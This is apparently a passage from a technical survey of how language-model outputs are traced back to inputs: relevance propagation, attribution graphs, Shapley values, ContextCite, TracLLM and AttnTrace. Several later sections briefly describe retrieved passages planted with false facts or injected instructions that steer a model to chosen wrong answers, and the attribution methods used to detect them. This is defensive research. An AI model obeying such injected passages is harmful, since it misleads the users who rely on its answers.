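Relevance propagation passes credit back one layer at a time until it reaches the embeddings. ALTI-Logit begins with the last position. Its final vector is the sum of everything that attention layers and feed-forward networks have added there, so the logit splits into one contribution per block. ALTI-Logit divides each attention block's contribution among the positions that the block read. It then uses the earlier layers' contributions to trace those positions back to input tokens, much as attention rollout does with attention weights. As Arras and colleagues write it, leaving out bias terms,

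$$\sum_t R_t + \sum_\ell M_\ell = \text{logit},$$

where $R_t$ is the score of input token $t$ and $M_\ell$ is what the feed-forward network in layer $\ell$ added at the last position.

ALTI-Logit doesn't trace $M_\ell$ back to source words. Suppose attention brings "dull" to the last position and adds 1 to the logit for "bad", and a feed-forward network then uses that information to add another 2. Relevance propagation traces all 3 back to the input, while ALTI-Logit traces only 1, leaving two thirds of the increase without a source word.

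Both methods treat some nonlinear steps as linear. They hold each normalization layer's divisor fixed. ALTI-Logit and the standard form of relevance propagation also hold the attention weights fixed, but AttnLRP doesn't.

Arras and colleagues compared the methods on about 29,000 natural sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. They used each method to attribute the difference between the logits of the verb's singular and plural forms to the input tokens, and counted a success when the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

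| Model | ALTI-Logit | Relevance propagation, attention fixed | AttnLRP | Gradient times input | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 86.7% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 26.2% | 27.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 88.5% | 82.3% | 77.9% | 32.1% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 69.0% | 69.0% | 88.4% | 36.5% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.4% | 74.7% | 88.5% | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| BERT base | not adapted | 68.8% | 77.5% | 29.2% | 8.0% |

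The ranking of methods reverses between GPT-2 and Llama, and Arras and colleagues can't yet explain why. An analyst should therefore choose a method tested on the same model family. Gradient times input, which traced the comma perfectly in the worked model, barely beats random scores on GPT-2 XL and falls below them on GPT-2 small. The worked model is linear, so its gradient describes it everywhere, which isn't true of real, nonlinear networks.

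Sinks may explain part of ALTI-Logit's poor result on Llama. In heat maps for Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit gave high relevance to the subject but also to the beginning-of-text token. That token can take one of the top two places, so excluding it would probably raise the score.

The test measures whether attributions agree with grammar, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Scores also depend heavily on which words are marked correct. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence as correct even when it belonged to a different verb. With those labels, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 for GPT-2 small on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect. Arras and colleagues got 0.81 with corrected labels.

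### Decomposition into named paths

A score per word doesn't show the route information took to the output, even when it credits the right word. In the worked model, "dull" contributes 0.2 to the output directly and 0.8 through the comma. Listing both paths shows where the evidence came from and where the model read it.

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, present a method called UNPACK that produces such lists from one run of the model. It treats attention heads and feed-forward networks as the same kind of operation, a lookup in which keys determine which values to add to the residual stream. Everything at a position is a sum of what earlier components wrote there, so an attention score is a sum too. If $c_{mj}$ is what component $m$ wrote at position $j$, then, after normalization,

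$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_m q_i \cdot (c_{mj} W_K).$$

UNPACK first measures how much each component adds to the output's logit. It splits a head's credit among the positions the head read, then among the components that wrote to each position. It repeats this until the credit reaches the embeddings. A component can affect a head through the head's query, key or value, and UNPACK labels each step with the one involved.

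The test used 100 prompts like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Alice". Earlier researchers had worked out which attention heads do this. With BOS excluded, the versions of UNPACK that followed only keys ranked the correct name first in 38% to 58% of prompts, while those that followed queries, keys and values did so in 98% or 99%.

With BOS included, two of those three better versions fell to 64% and 51%, while the third stayed at 97%. The third version credits each position according to how far that position's value vector points along the head's actual output, as in the projection formula for correcting attention maps. At three heads that copy names, the cosine similarity with the output was 0.93 for "Alice" and 0.08 for BOS. Chen and colleagues call this rule robust to sinks, but it wasn't enough by itself. Excluding BOS raised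 the keys-only version that used the rule from 21% to 58%.

UNPACK can also distinguish two copies of the same word. For the model's preference for "Bob" over "Alice", it gave the first "Bob" 22 points of credit and the second 7. In control prompts with three different names, it gave the name in the second position 24 points toward the prediction of that name. This fits the known mechanism, in which heads detect the repeated name at its second appearance and suppress it.

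The trace can start at any component, so it can help show what a particular position holds. Chen and colleagues started from heads with known jobs and found the expected earlier heads in at least 95% of cases. A head counted as found if it ranked among the top 100 components, so the median ranks, all 3 or better, are stronger evidence. Finding those heads also required knowing whether to look at queries, keys or values, because early components accumulate credit just by lying on many paths. Nobody has tested UNPACK on a comma that summarises a clause, or on any task besides this one.

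### Attribution graphs

The paths in a long list share many steps, and an attribution graph draws each shared step once. Its nodes are pieces of the model's internal state, and its edges show how much each piece contributed to a later one. In the worked model, the graph has an edge from "dull" to the comma and two edges into the output.

The nodes can be whole activations, as in the graphs that Tan and colleagues build with AttnLRP. Building these graphs requires no extra training and works for prompts of over 12,000 tokens. Anthropic's original attribution graphs use features, which are directions in activation space that researchers can often label, for example as "name of an aunt or uncle". Finding features requires training another network for each model. A comma that holds both the sentiment of a clause and its subject would be one node in the first kind of graph and several in the second.

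Graphs need pruning to be readable. Tan and colleagues keep the largest edges between two layers until these account for 85% of the relevance. This discards the smallest edges, so evidence spread thinly over many words is the most likely to be lost.

Information can also pass through text that the model has just written. If a model works out a sum in one sentence and states the answer in the next, the answer may depend on the prompt mostly through the first sentence. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace this with a method called CAGE. They score the influence of every earlier sentence on each generated one, set negative scores to zero, and scale the rest to sum to 1. With these scores in a matrix $A$, the total influence along all paths is

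$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

Suppose the answer draws 0.1 from each of two prompt sentences and 0.8 from an intermediate step, and that step draws 0.7 from the first sentence and 0.3 from the second. The two sentences have equal direct scores. Including what reaches the answer through the intermediate step, the first sentence scores 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66 and the second scores 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34.

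In tests on two Llama and two Qwen models, CAGE covered the relevant sentences of school mathematics problems better than direct scores in 17 of 20 comparisons. It also did better in all 40 comparisons on that dataset when Walker and Ewetz deleted sentences in order of score and tracked the fall in the output's probability. But CAGE sets negative scores to zero, which hides sentences that made the answer less likely. And because each row sums to 1, CAGE attributes the whole answer to the prompt even when the model relied on something it learned in training.

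### Why a head attended where it did

So far the worked model has treated 0.8 as a constant. Now suppose that the prompt also contains a question about the film, which makes the last layer attend to the comma. Write $q = 1$ if the question is there and $q = 0$ if it isn't:

$$y = 0.2\,x + 0.8\,q\,c .$$

Removing the question lowers the output by 0.8. A method that freezes attention treats $0.8q$ as a fixed weight, so it gives the question a score of zero and attributes the whole output to "dull". If we ignore the softmax, splitting each product equally, as AttnLRP does, gives the question 0.4 and "dull" 0.6.

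Freezing the weights makes the influence of one feature on another linear and easy to add up. But Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, concede that freezing them made Anthropic's original graphs useless for many prompts. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which shows that the model copied the name but not why it attended to that word.

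Their extension explains the attention score itself. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to write an activation as a sum of a few features, provide a list of features at the query position and another at the key position. Multiplying out the dot product gives one term for each pair:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{m,n} a_m b_n\, \big(f_m^{\top} W_{QK}\, g_n\big) + \text{bias and error terms}.$$

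Here $a_m$ is the strength of feature $f_m$ at the query position, $b_n$ is the strength of feature $g_n$ at the key position, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The method also calculates each head's share of each edge in the graph, so analysts know which heads' scores to examine.

For "Aunt Sally", the largest terms showed that heads were attending to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", only where those heads compute their keys. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of copying "Sally". They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze attention in the other heads, probably because those heads otherwise compensate.

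A word can also decide the answer through attention alone. Haiku says "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, similar features at "banana" feed the answer, but one set of heads carries them when "banana" is combined with "yellow" and another when it is combined with "red". When Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". A trace with frozen attention would show the information taken from "banana" but not how the colour determined which heads took it.

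In a multiple-choice question, the attention heads attended to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. Suppressing the feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one changed the model's choice. But each intervention covered every token from the start of one option's text to the start of the next, including the line break and bracket in between, so the results can't show whether the model stored the feature on the words or on the formatting.

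The extension explains attention scores before the softmax. A position's final weight also depends on the scores of other positions, and analysts still have to look for those effects by hand. A trace can also miss a step when the autoencoders fail to capture part of the activation, which is why Kamath and colleagues couldn't fully trace how the "correct answer" feature arises.

### A test on failures from standard benchmarks

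Tan and colleagues asked whether tracing helps explain real mistakes. They collected failures by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks. IFEval tests instruction following, MATH tests mathematics, and EvalPlus tests coding. GAIA2 tests agents on long tasks, and its inputs average 12,374 tokens.

For each failure, four language models proposed the first wrong token and people checked it. The researchers then looked for an alternative token that would put the model back on a correct path, and traced the difference

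$$\Delta = \text{logit(wrong token)} - \text{logit(alternative)} .$$

Subtracting cancels anything that raises both tokens equally. The study kept only cases with a difference above 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely as the alternative. On each benchmark, 17% to 41% of the failures passed all the filters, mostly because no single token fixed the rest. The findings therefore apply to mistakes that a single token can fix.

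Two annotators judged whether the cause was visible in the heat map over the input, only in the attribution graph, or in neither. Their detailed statistics cover 57 failures from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH. The heat map showed the cause in 34 of them (60%) and gave no clue in the other 23. The number of those 23 that the graph could explain varied widely by task. In a first round of labelling, the heat map or the graph explained 18 of 21 failures on IFEval, 12 of 19 on EvalPlus and 5 of 16 on MATH. These figures are rough because the annotators later revised their criteria. The heat map was enough in most cases on GAIA2, as it was on IFEval and EvalPlus.

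The most common cause was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant word. For example, Qwen3-0.6B used a comma in an itinerary after being told not to use any, and its heat map showed no influence from the word "commas" against using one. In Qwen3-4B, the same word clearly weighed against the comma.

On the angle-bracket prompt, the model should have written an opening bracket but wrote "First". The heat map showed strong influences on both sides but not why "First" won. The graph showed that the bracket token's relevance rose from 6.7 to 14.0 at layer 16, as it gathered information from earlier words such as "brackets". But later layers drew more from "First", and the wrong token won by 5.25.

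Many of the unexplained mathematics failures may have no source word to find. In one, the model wrote a wrong digit when continuing the decimal expansion of $1.0175^{20}$. The mistake probably happened in the calculation, which a graph of whole activations can't show in enough detail. In another, most of the relevance led back to BOS. Since BOS can't carry anything from the prompt, this points to a built-in preference of the model, which is also how Tan and colleagues interpret it.

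Whether a cause is "visible" is partly a matter of judgement. The annotators initially agreed on 71% of cases for IFEval, 50% for MATH and 47% for EvalPlus. Agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88% after they discussed the categories. The paper's counts are also inconsistent, since its filtering rates imply about 145 usable failures on these three benchmarks, but it analyses 57.

A masking test relied less on judgement. In 60 failures from all four benchmarks, the researchers hid the highest-scoring input tokens one by one until the model stopped preferring the wrong token. On average, they had to hide 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with attention held fixed and 3.7 with plain gradients. Both forms of relevance propagation therefore found influential tokens, and the choice between them mattered little. But hiding a token can also disrupt a model for unrelated reasons, and the researchers didn't compare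 these results with hiding random tokens.

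## Why one score per token fails for repeated or joint evidence

Relevance propagation and the other tracing methods usually produce one score per token. Even if the trace loses nothing, those scores can't show whether pieces of evidence repeat each other or work only together.

### Either passage or both

Suppose a model answers a question from passages A and B. Let $v(S)$ be the probability of the answer when the model sees only the passages in $S$, with $v = 0$ when it sees neither. If each passage states the answer, $v$ is 1 for A alone, for B alone and for both together. If the model must combine the passages, $v$ is 1 for both together and 0 for each alone.

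Shapley values average what a passage adds over every order in which the passages could arrive. If either is enough, whichever comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0. If both are needed, the one that comes last adds 1. Both situations average to 0.5 per passage. The pairwise interaction, by contrast, compares the joint effect with the separate effects:

$$I = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\emptyset).$$

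| Measure | Either is enough | Both are needed | Each adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Each passage alone | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Pairwise interaction | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Shapley values avoid the misleading zeros of leave-one-out, but they can't distinguish these three situations. A linear surrogate fitted to all four combinations of passages can't either, because its weights are also both 0.5 in every column.

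Real contexts can resemble the first column. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, gave Qwen3-32B a set of cybersecurity questions, each with six related passages. The passage that ContextCite ranked highest, shown alone, recovered 57% of the accuracy gained from all six. Removing that passage lost only 7% of the gain, so the other five could supply most of what it contained.

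Evidence can also be joint and redundant at once. Suppose a model is asked when a parcel arrived, and the text says that it left on Monday, that delivery took two days, and that it arrived on Wednesday. The model can answer from the last statement alone or from the other two together. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, work through a medical diagnosis with the same logic. In the parcel example, with the total set to 1, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the direct statement and 1/6 for each of the others, while leave-one-out gives all three zero. The interaction between "left on Monday" and "took two days" is +1 without the direct statement and 0 with it, so an interaction score also depends on what else is in the text.

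### Ten copies of one fact

Now suppose a long document states the answer ten times and also contains a distractor that raises the output by 0.15 on its own. Any one copy of the answer raises the output by 1, and further copies add nothing. Because the copies are interchangeable, they share that 1 equally, so each has a Shapley value of 0.1 and the distractor ranks first with 0.15. With six copies, each would score 0.167 and still outrank the distractor, but with seven, each would score 0.143 and fall below it.

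*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) uses the same symmetry argument to prove that $m$ attempts following the same reasoning path each get $1/m$ of their shared value. The rule doesn't depend on language models.

Splitting the credit also makes the top-k test unreliable. Removing the ten highest-scoring sources takes out the distractor and nine copies, but the output falls by only 0.15 because the last copy is still there.

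If you know which passages are copies, you can add up their scores. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) found that ContextCite gave all copies of a repeated fact about as much credit in total as a fact that appeared once. But the total shrinks when there are many copies. Suppose there are ten, and a linear surrogate keeps each passage with a probability of one half. A copy then matters only when the other nine are missing, which happens in about one of every 512 removals. Its weight is about 0.002, and all ten copies together get 0.02. With 32 random removals, there is a 97% chance that none of them removes every copy, in which case the trials provide no evidence that the fact matters. Changing how much text each trial removes can help, and is one of the remedies in the next section.

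*Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows how repeated evidence affects leave-one-out scores, using a text the researchers wrote themselves. Two sentences give the current dose of a painkiller and two name the person who issued it. The scores come from a small network that predicts how useful a set of sentences is for answering a question. Leave-one-out scored each of the four sentences between −0.1 and 0.1, about the same as irrelevant notes on hallway lights and meeting times. Their estimated Shapley values ranged from 0.5 to 0.8.

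Shapley values and leave-one-out performed about equally well on ordinary datasets. With the same network, estimated Shapley values ranked a supporting sentence above an irrelevant one 78.4% of the time on HotpotQA, compared with 77.9% for leave-one-out. Both scored 77.3% on a set of web search questions. When Chen and colleagues hid five relevant sentences in longer texts, the Shapley estimates needed about 500 samples to match leave-one-out. There is little reason to spend the extra computation on Shapley estimates unless the text is likely to repeat itself.

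### Why the gradient disappears

Gradients can miss repeated evidence too. Let $x_i = 1$ when copy $i$ is fully present and $x_i = 0$ when it is absent. A smooth version of "any copy is enough" is

$$f(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-x_i), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \prod_{j\ne i}(1-x_j).$$

With every copy present, each factor in the derivative is zero, so for two or more copies the gradient is zero everywhere. A small change to one copy can't affect the output while another is intact. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero avoid this by fading in all the copies together:

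$$\tau_i = \int_0^1 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\,d\alpha = \frac1n .$$

Integrated gradients give ten copies 0.1 each, as Shapley values do. For joint evidence, where $f = \prod_i x_i$, the gradient at the full input is 1 for every part, and integrated gradients again give $1/n$. In these examples, gradient times input fails in the same way as leave-one-out, and integrated gradients fail in the same way as Shapley values.

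The equal split is also less reliable than it looks, because most of the credit depends on how the model behaves on inputs that real text never produces. With ten copies, 89% of the credit accumulates in the first fifth of the path, where every embedding is at most a fifth of its normal size.

A token's score also depends on whether it is computed from the logit or the probability. A second "awful" may raise the logit for "negative" but leave its probability at 0.99, so the gradient of the logit can be clearly positive when the gradient of the probability is almost zero.

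### The duplicated-agent experiment

Jiang and colleagues measured how badly leave-one-out fails when each source has a duplicate. Their sources were three language-model agents, each answering a different part of a medical question. They scored the combined answer with a rubric and used the agents' exact Shapley values as the reference. Over 50 questions, leave-one-out scores had a rank correlation of 0.575 with the Shapley values and differed from them by a total of 15.08 rubric points per question.

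The researchers then assumed that every agent had an identical clone and added the clones' scores together. The correlation fell to 0.000 and the error rose to 21.18. In a version with four agents, the correlation fell from 0.443 to 0.000 and the error rose from 14.4 to 17.0.

The collapse follows from the definition of the score. Removing an agent changes nothing while its clone remains, so every score is zero and the error equals all the credit that the reference assigns. The experiment assumed identical clones, but two real runs of the same model would often give somewhat different answers. It therefore shows the worst case and doesn't measure how often real systems come close to it.

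On one of their questions without clones, the three agents' Shapley values were 3, 11 and 0, but their leave-one-out scores were 0, 8 and 0. We would get these numbers if either of the first two agents could earn 6 of the points and only the second could earn the other 8. Leave-one-out gave the first agent no credit even though the two agents overlapped only partly.

### What the Sum-of-Parts bounds cover

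Could a cleverer formula find better scores? With two passages, the answer takes one line. Suppose both are needed, so that removing A, B or both lowers the output by 1. If we predict each fall by adding up the scores $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ of whatever we removed, the total error is

$$|1-\alpha_A| + |1-\alpha_B| + |1-\alpha_A-\alpha_B| \;\ge\; 1 .$$

For any two passages, the smallest possible total error equals the size of their interaction, so no formula can eliminate it. Leave-one-out scores of 1 and 1 reach this minimum but mispredict the effect of removing both passages. Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5 also reach it, but they mispredict the effect of removing either passage alone.

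*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu et al., 2025) extends this to $d$ features. It studies self-attributing networks, which predict by summing contributions from parts of the input, so the contributions explain the prediction. In a per-feature network, each part is a single feature, such as one token. The paper proves lower bounds on the total error of per-feature networks for two kinds of function. One is a product of all the features, tested by deleting features, and the other is a sum of two overlapping products, tested by inserting features into an empty input.

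You et al. computed the bounds for up to 20 features and fitted exponential curves to them. Continued growth beyond 20 features is a conjecture. The growth is also less serious than it sounds, because the total covers all $2^d$ possible removals, and their number doubles with each added feature. Dividing the fitted deletion curve by this number gives an average error of about 0.23 per removal with 10 features and 0.18 with 20. But some removals have much larger errors. With 20 jointly needed tokens, the scores with the lowest total error are about 0.1 each, so they predict a fall of 0.1 for removing one token when the real fall is 1.

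The same paper proves that groups of features can bring the error to zero. For the product, a single group containing every feature is enough if the group counts as lost once any member is missing. More generally, explaining the networks exactly takes at most one group per product. This works well for joint evidence but badly for repeated evidence, because "at least one of ten copies" has 1,023 terms when written as a sum of products, so an exact explanation of this type would need 1,023 groups.

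The theorems concern networks built to explain themselves, but the arithmetic holds for any list of scores. It therefore also applies to an explanation made after training, if the model computes such a product and the reader adds up scores to predict the effect of removing tokens. The scores could still rank tokens usefully. Experiments are needed to show how closely a language model's behaviour resembles these products.

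### Why transformers don't add up token weights

In a second theoretical result, *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski et al., 2025) proves that a transformer can match an additive model on every input only if the transformer's output is constant or depends on the first token alone. An additive model sums a fixed weight for each token, so its output grows with every copy of a positive word such as "perfect". In a text that only repeats "perfect", all copies have the same value vector and the attention weights sum to 1, so an attention head outputs that same vector whether there are two copies or twenty. The proof extends this argument through all the layers.

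The proof leaves out position embeddings, which would let the network tell short texts from long ones. A BOS token that is always present would also help. Leemann and colleagues argue that the later layers would then have to undo the softmax for every possible input, which isn't feasible in a network of realistic size.

They tested this by training unmodified BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models on random sequences from a ten-word vocabulary, averaging about 15 words each. The correct log odds for each sequence were the sum of its word weights. On texts that only repeated "perfect", the transformers' output stayed almost constant as copies were added, while simple fully connected networks followed the rising sum fairly well. Each copy should have had an estimated Shapley value of 1.5, but the transformers' values were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. This is a harsh test, because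 such texts would almost never occur in the training data.

Their alternative, called SLALOM, gives each token $t_i$ a value $v$ and an importance $s$, and averages the values with softmax weights:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}\; v(t_i).$$

Suppose "dreadful" and "awful" each have a value of −3 and an importance of 2, and they appear with five neutral words whose value and importance are both 0. The output is −2.24. Removing one negative word raises it by only 0.45, but removing both raises it by 2.24, so the formula captures redundancy. It can't capture fully joint evidence, because an average never lies outside the range of the values, so two words that each give an output of 0 alone also give 0 together.

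When the researchers removed up to ten tokens from real reviews, SLALOM predicted the new output with up to 70% less squared error than the next best method. But Shapley values did equally well on a test that uses only the order of the scores.

The theorem covers all possible inputs, whereas an explanation made after training only has to describe one input and its shortened versions. Additive scores can do that quite well. Trinh and colleagues measured linear datamodeling scores of 0.87 to 0.97 for ContextCite with Llama 3 8B on two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset. These scores are rank correlations, so ContextCite ranks the removals well by effect but may misjudge how large the effects are.

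### The model's memory as an unseen copy

A model may also have learned the answer in training. This acts as another copy of the evidence, which editing the prompt cannot remove. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a documentation page that correctly states that a function works in version 1 of a programming library. If the model already learned this in training, removing the page changes little, and a removal-based method can score the page as irrelevant.

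Shapley values don't help when the model already knows the answer, although they do help with a visible copy. They divide up the difference between the output with every passage and the output with none. If the model is certain of the answer without any passage, there is nothing to divide, and every passage gets zero. Partial knowledge shrinks the scores. Suppose a passage raises the probability of the answer to 0.98. The log-probability rises by 3.0 if the probability without the passage was 0.05, but by only 0.2 if it was 0.80.

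To test this, the researchers fine-tuned three models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. Without any passages in the context, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on related multiple-choice questions rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 53.8% to 96.8%. They then applied four attribution methods before and after fine-tuning, using contexts with three passages from the training texts and three from texts the models had not been fine-tuned on. The three methods that measure changes in the output's probability gave lower scores after fine-tuning. Scores from TokenShapley, which compares the model's internal states, changed only slightly.

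Fine-tuning also changed the rankings. The overlap between the rankings before and after ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, on a measure that gives most weight to the top places and equals 1 for identical rankings. Two random orders of six passages would score about 0.33, so for some methods the overlap was barely above chance. Memory may not explain all of this, because fine-tuning changes a model in other ways, and TokenShapley's rankings overlapped by only 0.42 to 0.46 even though its scores hardly changed. Models fine-tuned on unrelated texts would be a useful control.

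The researchers also used the scores to guess whether each passage came from the fine-tuning texts. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They tested only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any passage, so removing either kind of passage may have had little effect, which could explain the low accuracy.

A score near zero is correct if we are asking whether the output would change without the passage. It is misleading when someone takes it to mean that the passage doesn't support the answer, or deletes the passage as useless. Trinh and colleagues want a method to keep crediting such a passage, which is more than the usual definition of contributive attribution requires.

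Running the model once without any passages reveals most cases of this kind. If the answer is still likely, you can't infer much from low passage scores about whether the passages support it. If the answer is likely only with the passages, but every leave-one-out score is near zero, the passages probably repeat each other.

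## Methods that recover repeated or joint evidence

ContextCite, the linear surrogate method, is a good starting point because it needs only 32 to 256 model runs, each with about half of the passages removed at random. It fits its weights to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the original output, because this quantity has no upper or lower limit. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it with two models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 runs, it matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention and gradients. It also gave injected instructions the highest score of any source in over 95% of attacks.

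### Choosing how much text to remove

This procedure fails when a fact appears ten times, but keeping less text in each trial helps. Suppose each passage is kept with probability $q$, and we fit the answer's probability directly, without the penalty that pushes most weights to zero. With enough trials, each of $n$ copies gets a weight of $(1-q)^{n-1}$, the chance that all the others are missing. When two passages are needed together, each gets a weight of $q$, the chance that the other is present.

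| Share of passages kept | Weight of each of ten copies | Weight of each of two jointly needed passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.387 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.002 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.000000001 | 0.9 |

If we add a distractor that always raises the output by 0.15, only the copies outrank it when we keep 10% of the text, and only the jointly needed passages do when we keep 50%. As the keep rate $q$ approaches 1, the method becomes leave-one-out, and as $q$ approaches 0, it becomes testing each passage alone. An analyst who doesn't know what kind of evidence to expect should therefore run it at both a low and a high rate and follow up any passage that scores well in either. The low-rate weights are only good for ranking, because the weights of the ten copies add up to 3.9 although the copies together raise the output by 1.

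### TracLLM

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses several kinds of removal and narrows the search in rounds. It splits the context into groups, scores each group as a whole, keeps the best $K$ groups, cuts those in half and repeats until every group is a single passage. With 200 passages and $K=5$, the search starts with eight groups of 25 and takes six rounds, with at most ten groups in each.

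The search runs three times, each time with a different score: the output's probability given the group alone, a doubled leave-one-out score, and a Shapley value estimated from 20 random orders. A passage's final score is the highest of the three. For the 200 passages, this takes up to about 1,300 model runs, nearly all of them for the Shapley values. Estimating Shapley values for each passage directly, with the same number of orders, would take 4,000 runs.

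TracLLM also changes the Shapley value by averaging only the largest 20% of a passage's contributions. One of ten copies has an ordinary Shapley value of 0.1, but the largest 20% of its contributions are half ones and half zeros, so they average 0.5, well above the distractor's 0.15. One of two jointly needed passages similarly rises from 0.5 to 1. However, the scores no longer add up to the total effect, and a high score doesn't show whether the passage was enough alone or needed another passage.

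Wang and colleagues prove that the search with Shapley values finds every relevant passage if $K$ is at least the number of relevant passages and either any one of them produces the output or the output needs all of them. The guarantee doesn't cover mixed cases, such as the parcel whose arrival day follows either from one statement or from two others together. The search can also miss a relevant passage grouped with one that cancels its effect, because the group then scores low and drops out early.

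In one experiment, TracLLM gave the model 50 retrieved passages per question, including five planted false ones that could each lead it to a chosen wrong answer. On questions from HotpotQA, TracLLM's search found 80% of the planted passages in 135 seconds, while testing each passage alone found 77% in 2 seconds. The search therefore adds little when each planted passage can cause the wrong answer by itself.

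The search is worth the extra computation when evidence is joint. In another experiment, one planted passage attributed a false fact to an entertainment magazine, and a second contained an instruction to answer from that magazine. TracLLM found 91% of these passages, while testing each passage alone found 36%.

Searching for a fixed number of passages, $K$, fails if there are more than $K$ copies of the evidence. To fix this, we remove the $K$ passages found, check whether the output changes, and search again if it doesn't. With ten copies of an injected instruction and $K=5$, this took 2.11 searches on average and found 80% of the affected passages.

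Another way to reduce the number of model runs is to compute Shapley values for something simpler than the language model. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) finds the places in the context where the preceding text is most similar to the text just before an output token. Each place votes for the token that came next there, and the method computes exact Shapley values for this vote. A context token can get a positive score only if it matches the output token. This suits names, dates and numbers copied from the context, but if a model answers "yes" by combining two premises, neither premise gets credit unless it contains the word "yes".

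### AttnTrace and divided attention

Removal methods have to find the right combination of passages to remove. Attention avoids this search because a model can attend to every copy, or to every part of joint evidence, in a single run. The usual attention score averages over all tokens in a passage, most of which get little attention, and it falls when several passages compete for the same attention. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) aims to correct both weaknesses.

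AttnTrace feeds the context and the finished output to a model. For each context token $i$, it computes $\bar a_i$, the attention from the output tokens averaged over all heads and layers. It then averages only the $K$ highest values in each passage. If $R_t$ is the set of those tokens in passage $t$, the score in context $C$ is

$$e(C,t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in R_t} \bar a_i .$$

The default is $K=5$, for passages of about 100 words. The highest values often fall on full stops. Wang and colleagues call these tokens attention sinks but suspect that the model gathers information about the sentence there, which would make them a case of routing. If the full stops were true sinks, every passage with a full stop would get a high score regardless of its content. The method's good results suggest that attention to these tokens depends on that content.

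To deal with competition, AttnTrace repeats the scoring on $B=30$ random subsets, each with 40% of the passages, and averages:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}[t \in C_b]\; e(C_b,t).$$

The theoretical argument for the subsets concerns a single head. Suppose $m$ tokens could each lead to the output. Let $q$ be the query, $d$ the length of the keys, and $\lambda$ the variance of the $m$ keys in the direction in which they vary most. Then the largest attention weight on any of these tokens satisfies

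$$a_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1+(m-1)\exp\!\big(-\lVert q\rVert\sqrt{2m\lambda/d}\,\big)} .$$

With identical keys, $\lambda = 0$ and the limit is $1/m$, so ten identical tokens get at most 0.1 each. The limit is much less informative when the keys differ, because $m$ also appears in the exponent. If $\lVert q\rVert\sqrt{2\lambda/d}=1$, the limit falls from 0.80 for two tokens to 0.70 for six, then rises to 0.96 for fifty. An experiment supports the argument better than the formula does. As the researchers replaced more ordinary passages with planted ones, the highest attention weight on a planted token fell steadily.

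The formula also doesn't explain why divided attention would make the *ranking* wrong. In one head with fixed queries and keys, adding a copy of a token lowers the weights of all other tokens by the same factor, so their order stays the same. The order can change when we average the weights over heads.

Suppose passages A and B both state the answer, C is a distractor and D is irrelevant. One attention head attends to passages that state the answer. It gives A a weight of 0.80 if B is absent, but gives A and B 0.44 each if both are present. A second head gives C a weight of 0.60 whenever C is present. In the full context, the average weight across the two heads is 0.22 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.30 for C, so the distractor ranks first.

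Scoring all six pairs of passages instead moves A above C. A gets 0.22 when paired with B and 0.40 when paired with C or D, for an average of 0.34, while C gets 0.30 in each of its three pairs.

AttnTrace, however, divides each passage's total by the number of *all* subsets, so a passage counts as zero in every subset that omits it. Over the six pairs, A averages 0.17 and C 0.15. The order is still right because each appears in exactly three pairs, but random subsets are less even. If A appeared in 13 of 30 random pairs and C in 17, A would get about 0.15 and C 0.17, and the distractor would again rank above A. With the default settings, a passage appears in 12 of the 30 subsets on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. Dividing each passage's total by the number of subsets that contain it removes this source of error without extra computation.

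### How well AttnTrace finds planted text

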